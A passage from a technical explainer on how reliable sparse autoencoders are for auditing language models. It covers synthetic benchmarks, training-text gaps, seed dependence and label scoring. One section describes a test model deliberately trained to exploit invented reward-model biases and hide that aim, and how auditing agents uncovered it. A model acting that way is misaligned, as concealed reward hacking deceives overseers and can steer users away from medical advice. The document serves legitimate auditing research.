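In a real model, nobody knows which features are missing, so Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Each feature was a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, giving 32 features per dimension, compared with about two in many earlier tests of this kind. On average, 20 features were active at a time, independently of one another. The researchers favored the SAEs by matching their settings to the data, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20.

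In the more realistic of two versions, the features' frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to about 6 in 100. All four types of SAE reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features (about 220 to 290 of the 3,200). Nearly all of these were among the most frequent. The Matryoshka SAE found a few more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

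The score could be so high because rare features contributed very little to the variance. All the features had similar strengths, so each one's share of the variance was roughly proportional to how often it occurred. The most frequent 8% accounted for a little over half of the variance, and the rarer half of the features accounted for less than 1%. About a third of the features were rarer than 1 in 10,000, like the concept in the example above. An SAE could fail to represent all of them and lose only about 0.002 of explained variance.

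TopK was the exception, recovering 43% of the features in this version and 99.9% in a simpler version where all features were equally frequent. The other three types recovered almost none in the simpler version, although their explained variance was about 0.67. The BatchTopK SAE, for instance, had a latent with a cosine above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. Rarity can't explain this failure, because the features were equally frequent, and a lack of information in the activations can't either, because TopK recovered nearly all of them.

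Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because its strict limit on the number of active features per token leaves training less room to find other solutions. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, TopK had no comparable advantage when they compared each SAE with versions whose weights were partly random. They therefore consider its success an artefact of the simple simulation and don't recommend TopK on this basis.

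The simulation may be harder for an SAE than a real model because its features interfere more with each other. Random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.1, so 20 active features produce interference of about 0.45 times the strength of a single feature. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, 160 active features would produce only about 0.26, if their directions were random. The simulation is easier in other respects, because real concepts are correlated and form hierarchies, and earlier experiments showed that SAEs handle both badly. The simulation shows that an SAE can reach an explained variance of 0.7 while missing most of the features, but because of these differences, its figure of 7 to 9% is not an estimate for real dictionaries.

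*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) includes those complications in a larger simulation, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are correlated, and some specific features occur only alongside general ones. The researchers gave their SAEs only 4,096 latents because they assume that a real model also has more features than any dictionary has latents. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best despite poor reconstruction. SAEs that used matching pursuit, the one-at-a-time selection method mentioned earlier, had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, the matching-pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but matched fewer of the true directions, because they had learned to exploit chance overlaps between directions.

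Korznikov and colleagues then tested their own four types on this benchmark and got a very different ranking. The table shows their results with 100 active latents. The last column is the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent.

| SAE type | Explained variance | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 0.889 | 0.499 |
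| Matryoshka | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Here the Matryoshka SAE did worst, and the type with the best reconstruction also recovered the features best. The two groups used different training settings and different measures of recovery, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, so it is unclear what caused the disagreement. An auditor should not choose a type of SAE based on either ranking. Even in the second set of results, an explained variance of 89% came with an average cosine of about 0.49. Both groups built their data with every concept as a single direction, so the failures can't be blamed on the linear representation hypothesis being wrong.

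### Training text that lacks the concept

How often a concept occurs depends on the training text, which the SAE's developer chooses. A concept that appears on 1 token in 10,000 of web pages may appear on 1 in 100 in another collection, where a latent for it would reduce average reconstruction error about a hundred times as much. If the concept never appears in the training text, a latent for it would not reduce the error at all.

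A test model based on Claude Haiku 3.5 is an example of how this can affect an audit. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes it as a variant that tries to do whatever it believes reward models favour. A reward model scores answers during training, and the model being trained learns to produce answers that score highly. If the scores have a systematic bias, the model can learn to exploit it.

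Anthropic's researchers gave the variant its hidden aim in two stages. They first trained it on text that included invented documents about a nonexistent research paper, attributed to a group at the University of Oxford. According to these documents, all reward models of a common kind share 52 preferences. Some are harmless, such as a bias toward recipes that contain chocolate, and others are dangerous, such as a bias against advising people to see a doctor. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to act on 47 of the preferences in its answers and to conceal this. An auditor who notices chocolate in odd places has found one effect of the hidden aim. To identify the aim itself, she must discover that the model has learned about the biases of reward models and is exploiting them.

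Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how a language model performed as the auditor. The agent could chat with the test model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. It solved the case in 13% of runs under realistic conditions, and often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to success. These rates may be somewhat high, since Anthropic had used the same test model while developing the agent.

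The SAE's usefulness depended on its training text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the test model, but failed with one trained on text without the invented documents. The second SAE had no clear latents for reward-model bias, even though the test model and its activations on any given prompt were the same in both cases. An auditor who had only the second SAE could have examined every latent on every prompt and found no trace of the model's aim. She probably would not have noticed the problem from the SAE's explained variance on ordinary text either.

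The concept may have been too weak in the activations for an SAE to learn it from ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide some evidence that it was readable. They trained a natural language autoencoder without the invented documents. On nine prompts, including a request for an omelette recipe, its descriptions of the activations increasingly mentioned reward models and sometimes named the Oxford study. But the researchers had started its training from a copy of the test model, which had already learned from the documents, so the descriptions may draw on what the copy had learned as well as on the activations.

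This comparison used a single test model with an unusual aim. The aim's central idea came from documents that exist nowhere else, which put a dictionary trained on ordinary text at a disadvantage. Such a dictionary will probably have latents for a more common tendency such as flattery, because web pages contain plenty of it. The comparison is most worrying for aims that a model learns from something rare in its training.

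### Is the SAE a search index?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an SAE may help an auditor mainly as a complicated way to search its training text for incriminating documents. The SAE's training text contains the invented documents, so some latents could easily come to represent their content. The labeller would look at the texts where those latents are strongest, which are the documents themselves, and write a label about biased reward models. The auditor would then read the label, look up the examples behind it and find the documents, though searching the text for "reward model" might have been faster.

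If that is all that happens, the SAE reveals something about the training data but little about the model. It would also be of limited practical use, because an outside auditor usually has no access to a developer's training text, and any auditor who does can search it directly.

However, an SAE can connect a document with the model's behaviour, which a text search cannot do. Suppose the latent for reward-model bias fires while the model adds chocolate to an omelette recipe, in a conversation that never mentions reward models. A search for omelettes would return thousands of ordinary recipes, but the latent points to reward-model bias as the explanation.

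That reading isn't conclusive, because the invented documents also discuss recipes with chocolate and the latent might respond to the topic alone. An auditor could check this by running the same conversation through the ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5 and applying the same SAE to its activations. If the latent fires just as strongly there, it is probably responding to the topic. If it fires only in the test model, the reading is evidence about what that model learned. The check is imperfect because an SAE made for one model may fit another less well, even if the two are closely related.

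The right training text may also not exist, because a model could develop an aim during reinforcement learning, or by combining facts from many documents, none of which states the aim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the second possibility as a separate weakness of SAEs, which may learn only concepts that their training text expresses often and directly. In their 2026 audit of the test model, an SAE trained on general text had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the bias that connects them.

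### Checking error on the audited prompts

A dictionary's published explained variance is an average over general text. An auditor can calculate the same figure for her audit transcripts, because she already has the activations and the reconstructions. Suppose a dictionary scores 0.80 on general text and 0.60 on the transcripts. Measured against the same *V*, the error has doubled, and she should be much more cautious about drawing conclusions from latents that don't activate.

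An auditor should compare reconstruction error on tokens at similar positions. SAEs reconstruct the early tokens of a text more easily, which is why Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each passage. Otherwise, short audit prompts could seem better covered by the SAE than they are.

The check works best for strong concepts. In the earlier example, the missing concept raised the error on its token from 0.2*V* to 1.2*V*. At a quarter of that strength, the error would rise only to about 0.26*V*, which would be hard to tell apart from normal variation between tokens. A low error also does not guarantee that the dictionary has a latent for the concept. As the simulations showed, an SAE can rebuild an activation quite well from directions that match none of its true features.

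If the error is high, the auditor still has to find out what it contains. Using matched prompts with and without the concept, she can average the error vectors in each group and subtract one average from the other. A consistent difference suggests that the SAE is leaving out part of the concept, although it may instead be leaving out something else that differs between the groups. She could also train one linear probe for the concept on the activations and another on the reconstructions, and see whether the second is less accurate.

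The auditor can also test the behaviour itself by replacing the activations with their reconstructions while the model answers, as in the test of next-token loss, and checking whether the suspicious behaviour continues. If the test model stops adding chocolate to its recipes but otherwise writes normally, the reconstruction has probably lost something the behaviour depends on. If its writing gets worse overall, the result is hard to interpret. If the behaviour continues, the reconstruction still contains enough information to produce it, though that information may be spread over many latents with unhelpful labels.

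### Training on the model's own outputs

An auditor with enough computing power can also train an SAE on text that the audited model has written. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that dictionary learning doesn't normally use text generated by the model under study, and they didn't use any to train their natural language autoencoders. About 95% of their training text resembled ordinary pretraining data, and most of the rest came from transcripts of earlier Claude models.

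Training the autoencoder on the model's own outputs would make the concepts an auditor is looking for more frequent in the training text. Suppose a concept is active on 1 token in 10,000 of web text but on 1 in 200 when the model talks with users. At the strength assumed earlier, its share of the variance rises from 0.01% to 0.5%. If the test model represents reward-model bias whenever it acts on one of its 47 preferences, its answers would supply many examples, even without the invented documents.

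This helps less if the model's aim shows only in rare circumstances. A few thousand ordinary conversations might contain no examples, and the auditor would have to provoke the behaviour before she could train a sparse autoencoder to detect it. She could include transcripts from her own investigation, especially any that seemed odd, but the resulting dictionary would reflect her suspicions.

Even if the SAE learns the right latent, its label may be wrong. A labeller who sees only the test model's answers would find chocolate in a recipe, then perhaps unnecessary advice or a missing recommendation to see a doctor. Because none of these texts mention a reward model, the label might be "recipes with chocolate" or "unhelpful suggestions". To find the connection to reward models, the auditor would have to check whether the latent also fires on other texts, including some about reward models.

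## Random seeds and whether features belong to the model or the dictionary

Developers have reasons, though debatable ones, for choosing a dictionary's size, sparsity penalty and training text, but there is no reason to prefer one random seed to another. The seed determines the dictionary's starting weights. Because many different sets of weights give a low loss, two runs that differ only in their seed can end with different features. An auditor using one dictionary may therefore report something she would not have found with the other.

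### Matching features from two dictionaries

The latents of an SAE have no meaningful order. Shuffling them doesn't change what the SAE computes, so latent 17 in one dictionary may correspond to latent 4,025 in another. Researchers find such pairs by computing the cosine similarity between the latents' directions. The simplest method matches each latent in dictionary A to the closest one in dictionary B, so several latents in A can share the same match. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) instead pairs each latent in A with a different latent in B, choosing the pairs that give the highest average cosine similarity.

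| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.96 |

Each latent in A has a close neighbour in B, but A1 and A2 have the same one. The best one-to-one assignment pairs A1 with B1 and A3 with B3, which leaves A2 with B2 at a cosine of only 0.30. Paulo and Belrose call a latent like A2 an orphan. In their data, nearest-neighbour matching and one-to-one assignment rarely disagreed, so most orphans have no close neighbour.

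They make the assignment twice, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if it gets the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. This threshold is far above chance, since two random directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.04. But it still allows angles of up to about 45 degrees. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, the directions for "blue" and "blue square" have a cosine of 0.71, so a test on decoder directions alone would count them as the same feature.

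### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the seed. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared only 30% of their features. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each shared 42%. They then trained seven more SAEs for Pythia. On average, about 35% of the latents in any one of the nine SAEs had no counterpart in the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added SAEs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Nine SAEs are few for such an extrapolation, but the results gave no sign that a handful would together contain every feature.

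Agreement between seeds was lower in larger dictionaries and in those with more active latents, and it rose with longer training. An auditor who picks a large dictionary to cover more concepts therefore also gets more features that depend on the seed. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Leask and colleagues matched 94% of latents between GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size, probably because their SAEs were smaller and used an L1 penalty.

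It is hard to tell from only a few seeds how reliably any one latent reappears. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but few latents were near that average. About 52% were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

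The 75% isn't directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries, a different model and activations from a different place in it, and they matched only decoder directions. Their comparison of SAE types on the same layer is more informative.

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
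| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The L1 design is by far the most consistent but has the worst reconstruction. Consistency alone is not a reason to choose it, because different runs can produce the same error. The L1 penalty shrinks readings in every run, and in Plascencia's simulations SAEs of this type almost never found the true concepts. Longer training helps TopK only up to a point, with about 8% of latents still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

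### Unstable features and the spaces they share

Unstable latents in the GPT-2 dictionaries fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their activation values were usually lower. Their labels more often described capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable labels and 32% of the stable ones. Given only the labels, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy, so an auditor with only one dictionary can get a rough idea of which features to distrust.

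Gerasimov and colleagues also removed latents from the reconstruction. Removing unstable latents reduced explained variance and worsened the model's next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones did, even though they removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower firing rate.

As a group, however, the unstable latents from one seed occupy much the same subspace (the set of all points reachable by combining a group of directions) as those from another, so they are not simply noise. The most important dimensions of the unstable group in one dictionary captured the unstable directions in other dictionaries almost as well as those in its own. The researchers infer that SAEs with different seeds often find the same region of activation space but divide it differently.

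For example, suppose dictionary A has three latents with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and dictionary B has three with the directions (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. In each dictionary, the directions have length one, are at right angles to each other, and together span the whole three-dimensional space. Every cosine between a latent in A and one in B is either 0.67 or −0.33, so at a threshold of 0.7 the dictionaries share no features.

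Dictionary A represents the activation (0.9, 0.6, 0.9) with the readings 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, and dictionary B represents it with 0.7, 1.0 and 0.7. Both reconstruct it exactly with three latents, and both sets of readings add up to 2.4, so the L1 penalty is the same. The training loss therefore favours neither dictionary on activations like this one. But an auditor who ranks latents by value would put B's second latent first and A's second latent last.

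The tie would break if the model also often produced (1, 0, 0), because dictionary A would need only one latent for it and so would have the lower loss. Ambiguity is therefore most likely where many concepts share a few dimensions and rarely occur alone. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in all directions of a 32-dimensional space and another 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds found the 80 almost every time. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the subspaces they covered were more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

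The shared subspace is of limited use to an auditor because it is so large. In GPT-2, the unstable latents had an effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions they fill) of about 60% of the full space, or more than 450 of its 768 dimensions. An auditor who knows only that part of an activation lies in this subspace can infer almost nothing about which concept is there. The researchers also acknowledge that the result does not prove that every unstable latent arises in this way.

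### Why this matters for rare concepts

An audit often looks for something rare, such as a model's reaction to one unusual instruction, and latents that rarely fire are the most likely to depend on the seed. The masking test found that these latents have little effect on average prediction, but it used ordinary text, where a latent for a hidden aim might hardly ever fire. It therefore could not have measured how much such a latent matters in the few conversations where the aim affects the model's behaviour. However, most of the unstable latents in GPT-2 seem to be about spelling and punctuation, which few auditors care about.

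Seed dependence also makes a missing latent weaker evidence that the model lacks the concept. Suppose that only 5% of seeds produce a latent for the concept an auditor is looking for. She would need 59 dictionaries to have a 95% chance that at least one contains it, since the chance that all 59 lack it is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 0.05. At the 12 hours per SAE that Korznikov and colleagues needed for Gemma-2-2B, training them would take about a month on one graphics processor. If 75% of seeds produce the latent, three dictionaries are enough. But she can't estimate the percentage for a concept she has not yet found.

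Each extra dictionary, like each extra prompt, adds another chance of a false alarm. She could treat any suspicious latents as leads and test each one on prompts not used in the search.

### Making dictionaries agree

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and estimated how often each remaining latent reappeared across seeds. They then built a new dictionary of 16,384 latents from those that reappeared most often and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on SAEBench. A dictionary built from the latents that reappeared least often did much worse.

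This is a good way to get a dependable general dictionary, but it selects against the rare latents that an audit may need. Some of the latents also became less reproducible during the brief extra training, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction. An auditor might do better to keep the whole pool and record each latent's reappearance rate beside its label, although this makes the list longer.

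Another approach is to penalise large weights during training. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added such a penalty to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M and compared three seeds. The proportion of live latents shared between seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, most latents died. In the setting they examined most closely, the number of live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared latents therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller increase than the rise in the proportion.

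Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, though they did not train a small SAE without the penalty to check. They point to a similar result by Martin-Linares and Ling, who retrained SAEs repeatedly, kept the most influential latents each time, and ended with a core of 197 latents out of about 65,000. If consistency requires such small dictionaries, auditors will have to give up coverage. Small dictionaries also tend to mix correlated features into a single latent (feature hedging).

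Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, avoid killing latents. In an ordinary SAE, the weights that detect a latent and the direction that it adds to the reconstruction can drift apart. Aligned training forces the product of the two to equal one:

*e* · *d* = 1

where *e* is the latent's row in the encoder and *d* is its direction in the decoder. If an activation gains one unit of *d*, the latent's sum before ReLU then rises by exactly one. All four latents in the first worked example happen to satisfy this rule. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with about 65,000 latents, the rule made dictionaries from different seeds more similar throughout training. It also improved reconstruction at most settings and left almost no dead latents. Of the three remedies, this one seems to cost an auditor the least, although the tests cover only two fairly small models.

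Giving two dictionaries the same seed makes them agree perfectly but provides no evidence about the model, so more agreement is not always progress. According to Brzozowski and Chung, this is roughly what happened with archetypal SAEs, an earlier design that seemed very stable because the compared runs started from the same directions. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google's researchers that they had also used a single seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope. An auditor therefore can't use that collection to find out whether a reading depends on the seed.

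### The sceptical argument

Seed dependence supports a broader argument against using features in audits:

1. Feature readings depend on choices that the model does not determine.
2. Choices that are equally good give different features.
3. No ground truth selects among those features.
4. So findings based on features describe the dictionary, not the model.

Feature readings depend on choices such as the seed, the dictionary size and the sparsity penalty. Readings from any instrument depend on such choices, and as with theory-ladenness, the dependence is not a defect in itself. It matters only to the extent that a different choice would change the particular reading. About half of the latents in the GPT-2 experiment reappeared in nearly every run, so the choice of seed hardly affects them. A sceptic could reply that other choices do affect them. Dictionaries of different sizes do disagree,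 but the sceptic has to show that this affects the latent in question.

The claim that equally good choices give different features is well supported if "good" means a low training loss, but less clear on other measures. Two dictionaries with the same loss may differ in how well a latent detects deception, or in whether adding its direction changes the model's behavior, and an auditor can test both. Different features may also describe the same thing, as in the three-dimensional example, where either set of readings can be calculated from the other. The claim holds for individual latents but is weaker for the information that a group of latents carries together.

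"No ground truth" could mean that nobody knows which features are right, or that there are no right features. The sceptical conclusion is much more plausible on the second meaning, but the evidence from seeds supports only the first. In the simulation by Gerasimov and colleagues, SAEs disagreed about the 20 features in the plane, even though these were real features that the researchers had put there. Disagreement between dictionaries may therefore only mean that SAEs fail to find the right features.

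In some cases there may be no right answer. If a model represents the days of the week as a circle in a plane, no pair of axes in that plane is more correct than another. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work arguing that seed dependence is expected for concepts like this. Whether the model has the circle is still a factual question, and an auditor could report the answer instead of a single direction.

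The conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true. An SAE's encoder is a fixed formula, so if a latent reads 3 on one prompt and 0 on another, the model's activations on the two prompts must differ. The dictionary determines which differences show up but can't create them. This is a fairly weak defence, since a random direction would also detect some differences between activations. It shows only that a reading always carries some information about the model, which may not be what the label describes.

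Seed dependence weakens some findings more than others. A count of a model's features for flattery, or a claim that a model has no feature for a concept, depends on the whole list of latents, which changes with the seed. But if one latent separates honest from deceptive transcripts, and steering along its direction changes the rate of deception, those results would still be true of the model even if every other dictionary divided the space differently.

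### Trusting what survives

The philosopher William Wimsatt called a result robust if several independent methods lead to it. On this view, an auditor should believe in a feature to the extent that it can also be found with other instruments. Chemists had good reason to believe in atoms once many unrelated ways of counting them gave about the same number, even though each method had its own doubtful assumptions.

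Gerasimov and colleagues provide some support for applying this to SAEs. They repeated their training procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. The proportion of stable latents fell sharply, and most features did not recur across seeds. If stability came only from the training procedure or the text, the SAEs for the random model should have been about as stable as those for the trained one. Stability across seeds therefore depends at least partly on something the model learned.

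However, SAEs that differ only in seed have the same training text, design, size and loss, so they can make the same mistakes. If the loss rewards an SAE for absorbing "labrador" into another latent or mixing two correlated concepts, it does so for every seed. A latent could therefore reappear in all 96 dictionaries and still miss the cases that matter. Changing the SAE design and the training text as well makes the test more demanding, and using a method without a dictionary, such as measuring a change in the model's behaviour, makes it more demanding still.

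Failure to recur is weaker evidence than recurrence. The features in the simulated plane were real, yet the latents for them failed to recur about three quarters of the time. An auditor who discarded every feature that failed to recur would make fewer false claims but would also discard some of the rare features she was looking for. It would be more sensible to match the standard to the use, requiring recurrence for a published finding but not for a decision to read a transcript.

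### A useful description or true units

Paulo and Belrose conclude from their results that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a complete list of the features the model really uses. On this view, two dictionaries with different features don't conflict, just as a map of a city's postcodes doesn't conflict with a map of its school districts. Which one to use depends on what someone wants to know.

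The pragmatic view suits auditors who use features to find suspicious transcripts, because they can check each transcript by other means. Orphans can be useful too. One of the SAEs for Pythia had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted quite well where it fired. Its closest partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. An auditor interested in legal text could still use that latent, whether or not other seeds produce it.

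But accepting this view means giving up some of the conclusions that made SAEs attractive for safety. Researchers had hoped to list every feature in a model and then verify, for example, that it would never lie. That would require a single correct list and a method for finding it. A useful dictionary can leave features out, so an auditor who finds no sign of lying in it can't rule out lying. Usefulness also has to be measured against a particular task, and two dictionaries that are about equally useful on average may still lead to different conclusions about the model under audit.

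Realists hold that a model has true units and that the aim is to find them. The seed results are evidence that current SAEs don't find these units, but they don't settle whether the units exist. A realist can hope for a better training method or look for the units somewhere other than in a dictionary.

### Neurons without a dictionary

The most ambitious recent version of realism comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire. Cammarata argues that the network's own neurons are the units to study, and that learned dictionaries mostly work around a problem that modern models don't have. These neurons are the units inside each layer's feedforward network, not the numbers in the activation vector that SAEs usually read. They take in that vector and add something to it. For some neurons, both positive and negative values matter, and Cammarata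 calls each end a pole.

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand 2 to 4%. If this is right, auditors could avoid much of the trouble described so far, because neurons come with the model and nobody has to choose their number, their sparsity or a seed. The model's training also had a random seed, but whatever that seed produced is part of the model.

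The argument depends on what counts as one function. A well-known neuron in an image model responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and for years it was a standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that mixes unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both share. Another neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops related branches as it learns. In a passage quoted by the blog thezvi, he adds that calling a neuron polysemantic often reflects the observer more than the neuron.

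Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that this definition is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and still regards several of the examples as polysemantic. His objection seems strong for audits, because when a neuron for "do it yourself" fires, an auditor can't tell from its value which branch is active. Cammarata says that his percentage depends on how many weak activations he counts, and an auditor might find a faint trace of something hidden in those activations.

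In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. The model has not changed, so the increase must come from better tools, a different standard for counting a neuron as interpretable, or both.

A fairer test of a loose description is whether it predicts anything. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical follow-up, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in another Qwen model. Using these descriptions, a language model could tell passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This only partly answers Nanda, because random text is an easy comparison, with few passages that almost fit a description, and the descriptions were most precise for strong activations.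 Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

They also found that removing the weakest 92% of the neuron activations they tested raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Although these neurons are spread over all the layers and an SAE usually reads only one, an auditor still faces far more readings than the few hundred active latents of a typical dictionary. The study did not test the claim that 90% of poles have one job.

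Even if nearly every neuron has one job, the neurons' directions can still overlap in the vectors that SAEs take as input. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons that all write into activations with 1,600 numbers, so their directions must overlap. SAEs were designed to untangle this overlap. An earlier Alignment Forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, also argues for separating the question of whether each neuron has one job from the question of whether directions overlap.

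Nanda also worries about combinations of neurons. As Hindustan Times reports, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The example is fanciful, but deception could well involve many neurons, none of which would look suspicious alone. Cammarata expects "deception" to break down into finer parts. An auditor who wants to measure it would then have to decide which neurons to group and how much weight to give each one. Her measurement would no longer depend on a dictionary's random seed, but it would still depend on choices that the model does not determine.

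## Feature labels and tests against random controls

A latent that reappears with every random seed can still have the wrong label, and a wrong label can mislead an audit even if the SAE is otherwise sound. Developers score their labels and run other standard tests on the whole dictionary. Good results on these tests are weaker evidence than they seem, because SAEs with random parts, and even SAEs for untrained models, can do nearly as well.

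### How a latent gets its label

Korznikov and colleagues labelled latents and scored the labels in a fairly typical way. For each latent, they collected up to 15 passages in which it had its highest values and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for a short description. They then gave another copy of the model the description, 50 passages in which the latent fired at varying strengths, and 50 random passages in which it did not fire. This copy predicted which passages made the latent fire. The label score is the share of correct predictions, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

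*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes some variations. In fuzzing, the language model is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the latent fired on the marked tokens. In simulation, an older method that takes more compute, it predicts the latent's values, and researchers measure how well these correlate with the real ones. Smith and colleagues also changed the first step by giving their labeller passages from every range of values and some in which the latent did not fire, which should produce better labels than the top passages alone.

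All of these scores measure how well a label predicts a latent, but an auditor needs to know how well the latent detects a concept.

### Two faults that top examples hide

A label can be wrong about when a latent fires. Suppose a latent responds to the letters "coff", and 96% of the passages it fires on are about coffee while 4% are about coffins. If the 15 passages shown to the labeller are drawn from the same mix, there is a 54% chance that none of them mentions a coffin, and the labeller will probably write "coffee". The test is unlikely to expose the mistake, because only about two of its 50 firing passages will be about coffins, and the label can still score 0.98.

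A label can also be right about every passage in which the latent fires even though the latent misses other passages about the concept. Suppose one passage in 1,000 is about coffee, and the latent fires on only half of those. The 50 silent passages in the test are random, so each has about a 0.05% chance of being a missed coffee passage, and the chance that the test includes at least one is about 2.5%. The label will therefore usually get a perfect score, although the latent's recall is 50%. The top passages can't reveal the problem because the latent fired in all of them.

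Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for missed cases. They had a language model write new passages similar to those in which a latent fires, then checked whether the latent fired on them too. This method needs no label. Many latents that seemed easy to interpret often failed to fire, and human reviewers confirmed that the new passages resembled the originals. The average firing rate on new passages fell as dictionaries grew, as one would expect from splitting and absorption. The test only covers cases like those already known, so it would not reveal that a deception latent misses a kind of deception unlike any of its examples.

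### Why the average label score can mislead

Developers usually report the average label score over a random sample of latents. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which this average would be misleadingly high. Most latents in their hypothetical dictionary each detect one bigram (a particular pair of adjacent tokens), so they are trivial to label. A few others, as many as there are numbers in an activation, reconstruct the rest and have no clear meaning.

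For example, suppose 14,080 latents detect bigrams, each firing on one token in 100,000 with a label score of 1. The other 2,304 each fire on half of all tokens and have a score of 0.5. The plain average is 0.93. But on a typical token, about 1,152 meaningless latents are active, while any of the bigram latents fires on only about one token in seven, so an auditor would learn almost nothing from the list of active latents.

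The remedy is to weight each latent's score *s* by its firing frequency *f*:

weighted score = (*f*₁*s*₁ + *f*₂*s*₂ + …) / (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

In the example, the weighted score is 0.50, no better than guessing. Real dictionaries are much sparser, so the problem is milder, but it still occurs. Smith and colleagues compared several SAE designs and found no clear pattern in the plain averages, but in the weighted scores, labels generally got worse as L0 rose. Frequent latents also tended to have worse labels than rare ones at every level of sparsity.

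Weighting scores by how often each latent fires gives an auditor a better idea of how readable a typical list of active latents will be, especially if she measures the frequencies on her own transcripts. But a latent that fires on one token in a million gets almost no weight, and it may be the one she is looking for. If a finding depends on a single latent, she needs that latent's own score.

### The coffee feature and the coffins

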